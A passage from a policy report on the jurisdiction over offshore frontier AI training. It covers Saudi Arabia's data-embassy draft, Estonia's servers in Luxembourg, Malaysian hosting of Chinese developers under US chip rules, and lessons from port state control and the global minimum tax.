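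Saudi Arabia might do better to regulate the provider of a virtual hub. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a home state could use the operators of overseas data centres as record-keepers and enforcers. In a virtual hub, the provider would have to be a Saudi company, even if a foreign group owned it. Saudi Arabia could require the provider to report any customer that uses more than a set amount of compute. This rule would concern the provider's own business and would not require access to the customer's content. The foreign customer might object that the rule interfered with the designated state's exclusive jurisdiction, but the objection seems weak if the provider reports only quantities it already records for billing.

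### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

The draft borrows its basic idea from a much smaller Estonian project. Estonia runs many public services online and wanted a copy of its most important records abroad in case of an attack or disaster. It chose a data centre owned by the government of Luxembourg, according to OECD OPSI, an observatory that collects examples of government innovation. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets for backup there, including the population, land and business registries and the court system's files.

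Estonia did not want to be the first country to argue in court that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, already covered the servers, as Laura Kask, who worked on the project, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore signed a separate agreement on 20 June 2017, and Luxembourg's government submitted it to parliament for approval that September (Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017)).

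Article 3 makes the premises "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution", in the text reproduced by ComplexDiscovery's *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022). Attachment and execution are ways of seizing property to secure or pay a debt. No Luxembourg official, including judges and police, may enter the premises or access the data without Estonia's approval, according to Euronews (2019).

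Estonia's data room in Luxembourg is on Luxembourg's territory, just as an ordinary embassy is on its host's territory, but inviolability prevents Luxembourg from enforcing its law inside. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, was therefore imprecise about territory when he told Euronews that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction".

The agreement would not protect a company's training run. Article 2 limits the premises to hosting "Estonian data and information systems", and their protection follows from the respect that states owe each other's official property. A private company's property has no such status, even if its government supports the company. Luxembourg also gave up very little, because a backup of another state's land registry is unlikely to harm anyone. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

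Only the private hub in the Saudi draft closely resembles this model. It could shelter a training run if the guest country's government trained the AI model for its own use, for example for its armed forces. Extended and virtual hubs go much further by making foreign law available to companies. For virtual hubs, a Saudi authority could grant this without a treaty for each foreign state.

### What Humain has built and what it has announced

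Most of the large projects that a hub law might cover involve Humain, a state-backed AI company founded in May 2025 and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Since 1 November 2026, the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has owned 51% of Humain and the oil company Saudi Aramco has owned 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain aims for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

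The table shows how far its main projects had got by November 2026. It draws mostly on EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026) and *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

| Project | Announced size | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Site for xAI | 500 MW | No public sign of construction |
| Oxagon, in Neom, with the Saudi company DataVolt | 360 MW in the first phase | First 100 MW under construction |
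| Riyadh, with the Saudi company Center3 | 50 MW | Contract awarded for the first 16.2 MW, due in 16 months |
| With Al Moammar Information Systems | 250 MW | First work orders in October |
| AI Zone with Amazon Web Services | $5 billion | Announced |

The site for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most relevant to frontier training because xAI develops its own large models, but it is also among the least certain. Reuters' *Saudi Arabia's Humain picks Goldman Sachs to advise on data centre financing* reports that Humain owns a minority stake in xAI. That stake gives the Saudi state a financial reason not to burden xAI with safety rules.

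In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for 84 MW of chips, including 50 MW for an American customer from June 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not identify the customer, so the 50 MW may be unrelated to xAI. Only the first 14 MW, about 6,000 chips, is due this year. The rest depends on final agreements, and Humain needs American export approval for its chips.

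Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, is the first named foreign customer at Oxagon and has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that this capacity should open in stages from the last quarter of 2027. In August, CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gave 2028 as the date for the first 100 MW. Nebius plans to serve customers worldwide, and no source suggests that it will train a frontier model at Oxagon. The Center3 programme lists training large models among its purposes, but its first site is small.

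The projects in the table that are under construction or under contract total about 370 MW, so the target for 2027 looks very ambitious. Funding is also far short of the plans. In May, Humain was seeking at least $5.3 billion for buildings and chips with a capacity of 2 GW, whereas Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE would imply about $76 billion for that much capacity.

Ordinary Saudi law governs all these projects unless a contract or treaty provides otherwise. Because the state controls Humain, it could ask the company to require its tenants to give notice of large training runs, much as the UAE could ask G42. The draft law would therefore take away an option Saudi Arabia has now.

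### Whose safety rules would apply to a training run

Such laws could let a guest country with safety rules apply them inside the hub, but developers could also use them to pick the weakest rules and avoid stricter hosts. On the question of who has authority, the draft supports the more hopeful view. It would place each kind of hub under the law of a particular state and give that state powers it would otherwise lack. Under the *Lotus* judgment, American officials may not enforce their law in Saudi Arabia without Saudi consent. The draft would give some of that consent in advance, since the designated state's authorities could, according to Al Tamimi, investigate and enforce their law in relation to customer content.

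If the United States passed a law requiring a safety evaluation before large training runs, it could punish an American developer at home for breaking it. In a virtual hub, it could also order the Saudi provider to hand over the training records. It is less clear whether it could order the provider to stop the run, since the orders Bird & Bird describes concern producing, disclosing and preserving content.

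But the draft does not require the foreign state to have any rules on AI training, and few states do. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggests that a hub could let the EU AI Act apply in Saudi Arabia without a complicated procedure. This may work for European data protection law, but a hub under Dutch law would leave the same gap in the rules on training as at Narvik. A developer that trained a model there and used it only for its own research would probably have no safety duties under Dutch or Saudi law.

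Developers would also have some choice of law. A virtual hub may use only the law of a state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, so an American company could not just name a third country. The company could perhaps set up a subsidiary there and make the subsidiary the customer. It might not need a subsidiary, because customer content includes the content of the customer's own end users. If Nebius were the customer of a virtual hub, a developer renting from Nebius would seem to come under Dutch law, wherever the developer had its headquarters. For extended hubs, the summaries include no requirement linking the operator's nationality to the guest country, so a government with few rules could offer to act as guest for foreign companies.

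The hub law would have little immediate effect on stricter hosts. Saudi Arabia appears to have no binding rule on training, so a developer wanting to avoid a Norwegian notice requirement could already go there, or stay in the United States. The law would add some protection against later Saudi rules, similar to a stabilisation clause in an investment contract. Competition could make such protection more common. G42 is already offering foreign governments "digital embassies" in the UAE, though for the governments' own data, and CMS expects other countries to follow the Saudi example.

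The draft therefore supports the hopeful reading in law, but in practice its effect today would be closer to the worry. Saudi Arabia could change that before adopting the draft and still allow data embassies. It could exempt large training runs from the transfer of authority, or approve a guest country's law for such runs only if that law required advance notice and a safety evaluation. Foreign governments could still keep their records in private hubs, and most companies storing ordinary business data would notice no difference.

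## Malaysia: Chinese developers training on American chips

Nobody has publicly announced frontier training in the UAE, Norway or Saudi Arabia. The best evidence that training has moved abroad comes from Malaysia and neighbouring Singapore and concerns Chinese companies. These companies cannot import Nvidia's most advanced chips into China, but until November 2026 they could apparently rent the same chips in South-East Asia without breaking American law.

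### The evidence for training abroad

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The newspaper cited people with direct knowledge of the arrangements, according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The companies rented machines from non-Chinese operators, and did so increasingly after April 2025, when the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The sources said that portions of the large training runs for Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models took place abroad, so other portions may have stayed in China. No compute figure is available for any of these runs, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether one passed 10²⁶ operations.

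ByteDance also planned a cluster with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company founded in late 2023. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* relays a Wall Street Journal report of plans for about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, which would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s. At 40% of its maximum speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. ByteDance reportedly wanted the cluster for AI research outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide, so it would probably divide the chips between training and inference.

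Aolani has reportedly rented H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. Aolani responded that it followed all export rules and that its customers did not own the chips. An Nvidia spokesman said the rules allowed clouds to operate outside controlled countries "by design". Neither company confirmed that anyone was training a model in Malaysia, and ByteDance and Alibaba do not appear to have done so publicly either.

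In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that rented data centres abroad would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of the year, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Three-quarters of that rented compute, or roughly 18% of China's total, would be in South-East Asia. The estimate includes inference as well as training, and the institute warned that the amount was hard to measure because cloud companies rarely name their customers. The trade paper DigiTimes expects ByteDance's planned capacity in Johor to reach 960 MW by 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews. That is about twice the capacity Epoch AI attributes to the Nusajaya campus, for which Epoch lists no user.

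DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, seems to have kept its training in China. The Financial Times's sources said DeepSeek had bought enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans. The Information later reported that the company was using thousands of newer chips that smugglers had taken out of data centres in South-East Asia. In either case, the training was beyond the reach of any South-East Asian government. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies rent powerful chips in Malaysia, but the evidence that they train frontier models there comes from unnamed sources.

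### Permits for chips, power and water

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, mentioned the requirement alongside existing controls under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Malaysia passed that act mainly to control goods that could help build weapons of mass destruction. For the chips, the ministry relied on the act's catch-all provision, which requires companies to notify the authorities before moving an unlisted item that they suspect will be misused.

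The permit is needed only when a chip leaves Malaysia or passes through it. Aolani's chips were meant to stay, so ByteDance could train on them for years without anyone needing one. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged a similar gap in November 2026. He saw no existing law he could use against companies that had bought chips for their own use in data centres, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

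The state of Johor has more influence before a site opens. Since 2024 a state committee has vetted data centre applications, and in its first months it rejected about 30%, largely because of pressure on water and electricity supplies. The federal government will also charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). By mid-November, 55 of the 117 data centre projects approved in Malaysia had begun operating.

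| Malaysian measure | What it governs | What officials could learn about training |
|---|---|---|
| Chip permit of July 2025 | American AI chips leaving or crossing the country | Nothing, if the chips stay |
| Vetting in Johor | Water and electricity use of proposed sites | The size of the site |
| Charges for reserved power | Electricity that operators book and do not use | Roughly how much of the site is running |
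| Planned disclosure law | Electricity use and imports of chips under American export controls | The most compute that those chips could supply |

Johari announced the disclosure law on 12 November. He wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each data centre. Officials would also learn the number of imported chips, which Norway's register lacks. But operators will have to declare only chips subject to American export controls. The operator of a site with only Chinese-made chips would have no chips to declare, even if the site were used to train a frontier model.

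The ministry also has no details yet about operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, because nobody had previously required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that companies that provide only the building and power may not know who ultimately uses the computing.

The Malaysian government could extend its authority to training through the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which the digital ministry expects to present to parliament in 2027. The bill would need to set a threshold for the number of operations used in training, regardless of where the chips come from, and require notice before any run that would exceed it. It would also need to make operators such as Aolani name the developer behind each large job, and let a regulator order them to stop the work. These powers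 would be new, since neither the chip permit nor the planned disclosure rules covers what the machines compute.

Malaysia could also amend the Strategic Trade Act's control list. The act covers electronic transfers of technology as well as physical goods, so the government could perhaps require a permit before a developer copied a large finished model out of the country. Officials could then ask for test results from the model itself. However, a developer could evade the rule by copying the model secretly, and Malaysia would be going further than the United States. The US had such a control on model files in its regulations but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

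### American rules on rented computing

For years the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not seem to restrict rental. A rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. BIS, the American export control agency, had also advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted rentals, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

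The administration then reversed course. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) released an interim rule to stop companies getting round chip controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

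This limit is far below what frontier training needs. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani would be more than 100 times the limit.

The rule also covers chips already installed. If an operator starts using them for a Chinese customer above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by having a non-Chinese customer train a model for it.

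BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems. A data centre could therefore keep running TikTok's recommendations without a licence, but it would need one to train a ByteDance language model above the limit. To rely on the exemption, someone must know what the customer computes and report the arrangement to BIS. If operators and exporters can do this for American officials, they will find it harder to argue that they cannot answer a host state's questions about training.

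The United States claims authority over a data centre in Johor because its chips contain American technology. It has neither territorial authority over the site nor nationality jurisdiction over a Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer. It enforces its claim from home by refusing further chips or blacklisting companies. Malaysia could in theory forbid its operators to comply, but Johari told them to follow the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify how the rule applies to services for third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)).

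A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS every month. American cloud companies can therefore keep importing chips into Malaysia while local operators wait for licence decisions, which could gradually increase the American share of Malaysia's compute.

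When BIS reviews an application, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that Washington may consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. The Malaysian government has since become more cautious in at least one case. On 12 November Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the local subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, over allegations that it may have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Less than two weeks later he said that agencies were verifying the matter, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. Megaspeed says it takes its export control duties "extremely seriously".

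The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud access to chips. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS can legally impose every part of the rule without it. BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already covered chips in data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

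Congress might settle the doubts in BIS's favour. The consultancy Capital Economics expects the annual defence bill, due in December, to restrict remote access further, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. According to the same analysis, the rule does not stop Chinese companies from renting data centres in the United States, although American cloud companies may not want them as customers. Meanwhile, the United States has loosened its policy on direct sales of some chips. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has judged certain exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

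### The trade agreement of October 2025

A year before the rule, the United States had sought Malaysia's cooperation through the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two governments signed on 26 October 2025. It set American tariffs on Malaysian goods at 19%, down from 24%, with 1,711 products exempt. In return, Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls and to prevent its companies from undermining them. It also agreed to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would endanger essential American interests.

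RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, describes a further "poison pill" clause that allowed the United States to end the agreement if Malaysia entered trade or economic arrangements that Washington thought harmful to US interests. An agreement among host states on AI training might count as such an arrangement, particularly if China supported it.

The agreement does not appear to be in force. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect only after both governments exchange written notices that they have completed ratification, which they had not done by February 2026 (Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026)). On 20 February the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on which the agreement was based. Johari declared the agreement "null and void" in March, but his ministry said within hours that he had "misspoken", according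 to The Statesman's *A deal under doubt*. Malaysia had received no American notice of cancellation at the time (Free Malaysia Today's *No US notice on trade deal despite court ruling, says Johari* (2026)). Griffith University's later *Malaysia and the United States* confirms that the agreement was never ratified.

Malaysia still cites the agreement when it helps its case. In late November Johari contested Washington's proposed new tariffs, arguing that Malaysia should keep the benefits of having been among the first countries to sign, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Because the agreement is unratified, it gives the United States little basis for demanding that Malaysia follow US export controls, but the United States can threaten tariffs without it. Malaysia exported about 233 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2025, according to Malay Mail's *Johari*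 (2026). By comparison, it has approved 385.7 billion ringgit of data centre investment since 2021, according to Kok and Latiff's *Nvidia fallout throws spotlight on Southeast Asia's AI boom*.

### A host between two powers

Malaysia has a stronger position than the UAE or Norway in one respect. An American developer that disliked Emirati or Norwegian rules could train in the United States, often on better terms. A Chinese developer that left Malaysia for home would lose access to the chips it came for, so it might accept a notice requirement or a safety review to stay. But Malaysia has this advantage only because of American export controls. The US government could remove it by refusing licences to the data centre operators, or by letting Chinese companies buy the same chips directly.

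If Malaysia required notice of every training run above a compute threshold, the rule would cover both ByteDance training on Aolani's machines and an American developer training on Microsoft's. Malaysia could enforce it through the local operators, without an agreement between China and the United States. An agreement among several host states could cover more training runs, though not those inside China or the United States.

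China might object to a Malaysian reporting duty because the information could reach Washington. Johari has said American officials who want confirmation about chips "can always check with the government", so a Chinese developer that declared its planned compute to the same ministry could reasonably expect Washington to learn of it. China's commerce ministry has already said the American rule breaches understandings between the two presidents, and has warned of unspecified countermeasures (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). It could see the reporting duty as an extension of that rule.

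Washington might object for the opposite reason. If a Malaysian regulator reviewed a ByteDance training run and let it proceed, the review could look like official approval of an activity that the United States wants to restrict. American officials might then conclude that Malaysia tolerated evasion, which would put the country's chip licences and exports at risk. According to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, the region has attracted investors partly because it is willing to do business with both powers. A government that depends on this would be reluctant to offend either.

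Malaysia could reduce both objections by having a separate regulator administer the safety rule under its own confidentiality law. The regulator would ask about planned compute, security and testing, and would apply the same threshold to every developer. It would not decide whether a customer could lawfully use American chips. Chinese companies might still distrust the arrangement, because the American rule would still require exporters to collect information about a data centre's customers.

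BIS's decisions on the licence applications due by February may determine whether any Chinese training remains to regulate. BIS reviews applications case by case and could attach conditions, so Malaysia could ask for licences that allow some Chinese training to continue if the developer gives notice and accepts a safety evaluation. The United States would gain some insight into Chinese models, and the Chinese developer would keep its chips. If BIS refuses most applications, the training will probably move elsewhere, and a Malaysian rule would apply mainly to American cloud companies and the few local operators that can still get chips.

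## Ship inspection and minimum tax: two cases in which host states acted together

A Malaysian rule on training could upset both China and the United States, and in any of the four host countries, tenants could respond to a rule by moving to a neighbour with easier terms. Governments have faced similar problems with foreign ships and companies, and in both cases they agreed on common rules. European ports have inspected foreign ships under a shared system since 1982. Since 2024, a growing number of countries have made large multinational companies pay at least 15% tax on their profits. The United States fought the tax and won an exemption from part of it in January 2026, so the tax is the better guide to how it might treat common rules on training.

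### Why European ports began to inspect ships together

Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country where its owner has registered it. The flag state is mainly responsible for the ship's safety, but owners can choose almost any flag, and some flag states do little to check their ships. A ship may rarely visit its flag state, but the countries whose ports it does visit have territorial authority over it during its stay, much as a host state has over a data centre.

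In 1978 several Western European maritime authorities agreed in The Hague to check working conditions on foreign ships. That March the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker owned by an American oil company, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil, which led to demands for a broader agreement. Fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) in January 1982, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, a summary by the International Association of Ports and Harbors. The memorandum covers safety at sea, pollution, and living and working conditions on board.

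The parties to the Paris Memorandum are maritime authorities. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), each authority enforces the international conventions that its own state has ratified. The parties wrote no safety standards of their own. They can amend the memorandum by a two-thirds vote if nobody objects within six months. They adopted the 46th amendment in May 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*.

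The preamble mentions a need to avoid distorting competition between ports. If Rotterdam detained unsafe ships and Antwerp did not, owners could send their cargo to Antwerp. Each authority therefore commits to a certain number of inspections each year, which makes it harder for a port to win business by letting unsafe ships through. A new member needs the consent of all existing members. It must also have ratified the conventions, employ enough qualified inspectors and have a reasonable safety record as a flag state.

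The agreement now lists 28 members, including Norway, Canada and Russia, though the others suspended Russia in May 2022. Eight similar agreements cover other regions. Malaysia belongs to the Tokyo agreement, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE belong to the Riyadh agreement, so all four host states already take part in such a system.

### How inspectors choose, detain and ban ships

Inspectors cannot visit every ship, so a shared database gives each one a risk score. The table shows the points in the 2019 text.

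| Characteristic of the ship | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the "black list" of flags with many detentions | 1 or 2, depending on the record |
| Certificates from an organisation with a poor record | 1 |
| Managed by a company with a poor record | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

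A ship with five points is considered high-risk. A 15-year-old oil tanker gets three points for its type and age, and two more if it flies the flag of the Comoros, which has one of the worst records. That tanker is due for inspection five to six months after its last one. The same tanker under the Norwegian flag would be standard-risk and due after 10 to 12 months. The safest ships can go 24 to 36 months without an inspection. An accident or a report from another member can bring any ship's inspection forward.

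Authorities enter their inspections in the database every day, so an inspector in Norway can see what a colleague in Spain found the week before. The system also rates each company on its whole fleet's record, so one badly kept ship can lead to more inspections of the company's other ships. The public can look up the reason for each detention, the company responsible and, for bulk cargoes, the charterer that hired the ship.

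If inspectors find a clear hazard, the authority must hold the ship until the owner removes the hazard, although it may let the ship sail to a repair yard. The owner pays for the inspection. The owner can appeal, but the ship remains held during the appeal.

Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from every port in the region. A ship whose flag is on the black list faces a ban after more than two detentions in 36 months. For flags on the "grey list", which have middling records, the period is 24 months. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second 12 months and the third at least 24, and a further detention makes the ban permanent. A ship that leaves port despite a detention order also risks a ban. The memorandum only recommends the bans for repeated detentions, but a European Union directive makes similar rules binding on members that are in the Union.

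### Ships from countries that never signed

An owner might try to avoid a convention by registering a ship in a country that has not ratified it. The rule of "no more favourable treatment" prevents this. Inspectors examine such a ship in more detail and can restrict it until it is comparably safe. For example, they apply international limits on air pollution from ships even to ships from countries that have not accepted those limits (Ship Inspection, *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule*). Lo Piccolo (2022) explains for the Bahamian ship registry, in *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause*, that without the rule, ships from countries that had ratified would be at a competitive disadvantage.

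The flag state takes on no treaty obligation under this rule. Its ship must meet the standard only because it has entered the port of a country that applies the convention. The rule works only where the port state has ratified the convention, because otherwise that state has no standard to apply.

Members have applied the system to the ships of rival powers. Between 2023 and 2025, they inspected American ships 139 times, Chinese ships 294 times and Russian ships 83 times, according to the Paris MoU's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026). They detained one American, five Chinese and five Russian ships. None of the three countries currently takes part in the agreement, though the US Coast Guard attends as an observer.

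### Whether ships became safer

In 2025 members carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 60% of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections, and issued 19 bans. Inspectors seem to know which ships to target. The report's figures imply that the ten flags on the black list accounted for about 5% of inspections from 2023 to 2025 but 20% of detentions. Ships flying Norway's flag were detained in 1.3% of inspections, and those flying Cameroon's in 32%.

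These figures do not show whether the system has made shipping safer. The detention rate was about 3% in 2019, and its rise since could mean that ships have got worse or that inspectors have got better at choosing which ships to inspect. The Paris MoU found no particular type of fault behind the rise and treats it as a possible sign of falling standards.

According to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, accidents in the Tokyo agreement's region have declined, and the decline correlates strongly with the detention rate. This is the Tokyo organisation's assessment of its own work, and newer ships and better navigation equipment could also explain much of the decline.

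There is little sign of ships moving to laxer ports. The detention rate under the Black Sea agreement reached 6.78% in 2025, its highest since 2007, according to *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*, a notice from the marine surveyors' institute IIMS. Ships in poor condition may have gathered there, but the ports are not lax, since they detain a larger share of ships than the Paris members do. The war in Ukraine also makes the region hard to compare with others.

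Some owners avoid inspection by keeping their ships out of port altogether, since port inspectors have no regular way of reaching them elsewhere. The Paris MoU warns of possibly substandard ships that pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, and of a rise in false flags and fraudulent certificates.

### A ship in port and a model in training

The shared database would be the easiest part to copy. If a developer hid a large training run from Norway, Malaysian officials could find out before the developer started its next run in Johor. Host states could also set lighter requirements for developers with a good record. Regulators could probably arrange both without a treaty, as the maritime authorities did, as long as their own laws let them share confidential information.

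Port inspectors enforce detailed standards that already exist. Defective fire doors are among the problems they find most often, and an inspector can check a door against the requirements of an international convention. No convention specifies what makes a training run safe, so host states would have to agree on a standard before they could enforce it together in data centres.

The larger difference is that a ship must call at the ports where its cargo is loaded and delivered. A ban from the Paris region closes most of coastal Europe and Canada to it. A developer banned from the data centres of all four host countries could train in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, and still sell the model to customers in those four countries over the internet.

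Detention would also hurt a developer less than a shipowner. A shipowner loses the use of the whole ship, but a developer could continue training abroad with a copy of its partly trained model. Inference is closer to a port call than training is, because it is more tied to where the customers are.

### How the minimum tax removes the gain from abstaining

The minimum tax deals directly with the problem of business moving elsewhere. More than 135 countries and territories agreed on its outline in October 2021, according to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the negotiations. The tax applies to groups with yearly turnover of at least €750 million and sets a minimum effective rate of 15% in each country where they operate. No country has to adopt it, but all participants accept that others may apply it to companies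 on their territory.

Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a host country that taxes it at 5%. If we ignore an allowance for payroll and physical assets, the group owes another €10 million to reach 15%. Three rules determine who collects it:

- The host has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax. (The official name is "qualified domestic minimum top-up tax".)
- If the host does not collect the money, France can do so under the income inclusion rule, which charges the parent company for its low-taxed subsidiaries.
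- If France had no such rule, other countries where the group operates could collect the money under the undertaxed profits rule.

Digital Policy Alert's *G7 countries adopted agreement on global minimum tax* explains the two rules that apply to profits abroad, and RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* confirms the order of all three rules.

The group pays €15 million in every case. A host that decides against a top-up tax therefore gives its investor no advantage and leaves €10 million to other governments. A host is better off collecting the money whatever other low-tax countries do, so it does not have to trust them to adopt the tax too. At least three of the four host states (the UAE, Norway and Malaysia) have adopted a domestic top-up tax.

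Countries can still use tax, within limits, to compete for data centres. Since January 2026, the rules have let a group count tax incentives as if they were tax it had paid, provided the incentives are generally available and depend on spending or production. The limit is 5.5% of the group's payroll costs or of the yearly depreciation of its physical assets in the country, whichever is greater. Data centres have few staff but very expensive equipment. A company that owned a site costing $7.6 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE, and wrote it off evenly over five years could receive about $84 million a year in incentives that count as tax paid.

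### The retaliatory tax of 2025

The United States has its own minimum taxes and objected to foreign governments adding to them. The undertaxed profits rule was especially contentious because it could let other countries tax an American group on profits it made in the United States.

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill with a new section 899, which the press called the "revenge tax". It would have raised American tax rates by up to 20 percentage points for people and companies from any country with an "unfair foreign tax". Mayer Brown's *US House Passes Bill Targeting Unfair Foreign Taxes* (2025) lists the undertaxed profits rule, digital services taxes and diverted profits taxes as examples. The Treasury could have added others that it considered extraterritorial or discriminatory.

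The House version also covered foreign governments, according to Mondaq's *Summary of Proposed Section 899 of the US Internal Revenue Code*. This could matter to hosts such as Norway, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, whose state funds have large investments in the US. Such a measure would let the US government penalise a host state over a data-centre dispute without acting against the data centre itself.

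The Senate Finance Committee proposed a milder version on 16 June. According to RSM, it cut the maximum increase to 15 percentage points, delayed the start until at least 2027, and based the rate increases on the undertaxed profits rule alone. Ten days later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, asked Congress to drop section 899 because he had reached a deal with the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. The law that Trump signed on 4 July did not include section 899, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes*.

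In its statement of 28 June, the G7 (2025) accepted that groups with an American parent would be fully exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. It called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding. Some threat of retaliation remained. Grant Thornton's *US drops proposed Section 899 retaliatory taxes* quotes the Republican committee chairs as ready to take "immediate action" if the other governments abandoned or delayed the deal.

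### What the January 2026 arrangement left to host states

The G7 could not change the tax for everyone else, so the proposal went to the wider body of 147 countries and territories, which approved the "side-by-side" arrangement on 5 January 2026. It exempts multinationals based in a country whose own system taxes both domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. The United States was the only country on the approved list that day, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy.

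The full terms, in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), exempt American groups from the two rules that reach profits abroad, but not from the host's domestic top-up tax. A host may not extend the exemption to that tax. The United States must in turn let companies credit the host's tax against their American tax on the same terms as other foreign income taxes. The exemption is narrower than Bessent suggested in June 2025, when he announced that the OECD taxes "will not apply to U.S. companies", as Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Deal Kills ‘Revenge Tax’ That Spooked Wall Street* (2025) reports.

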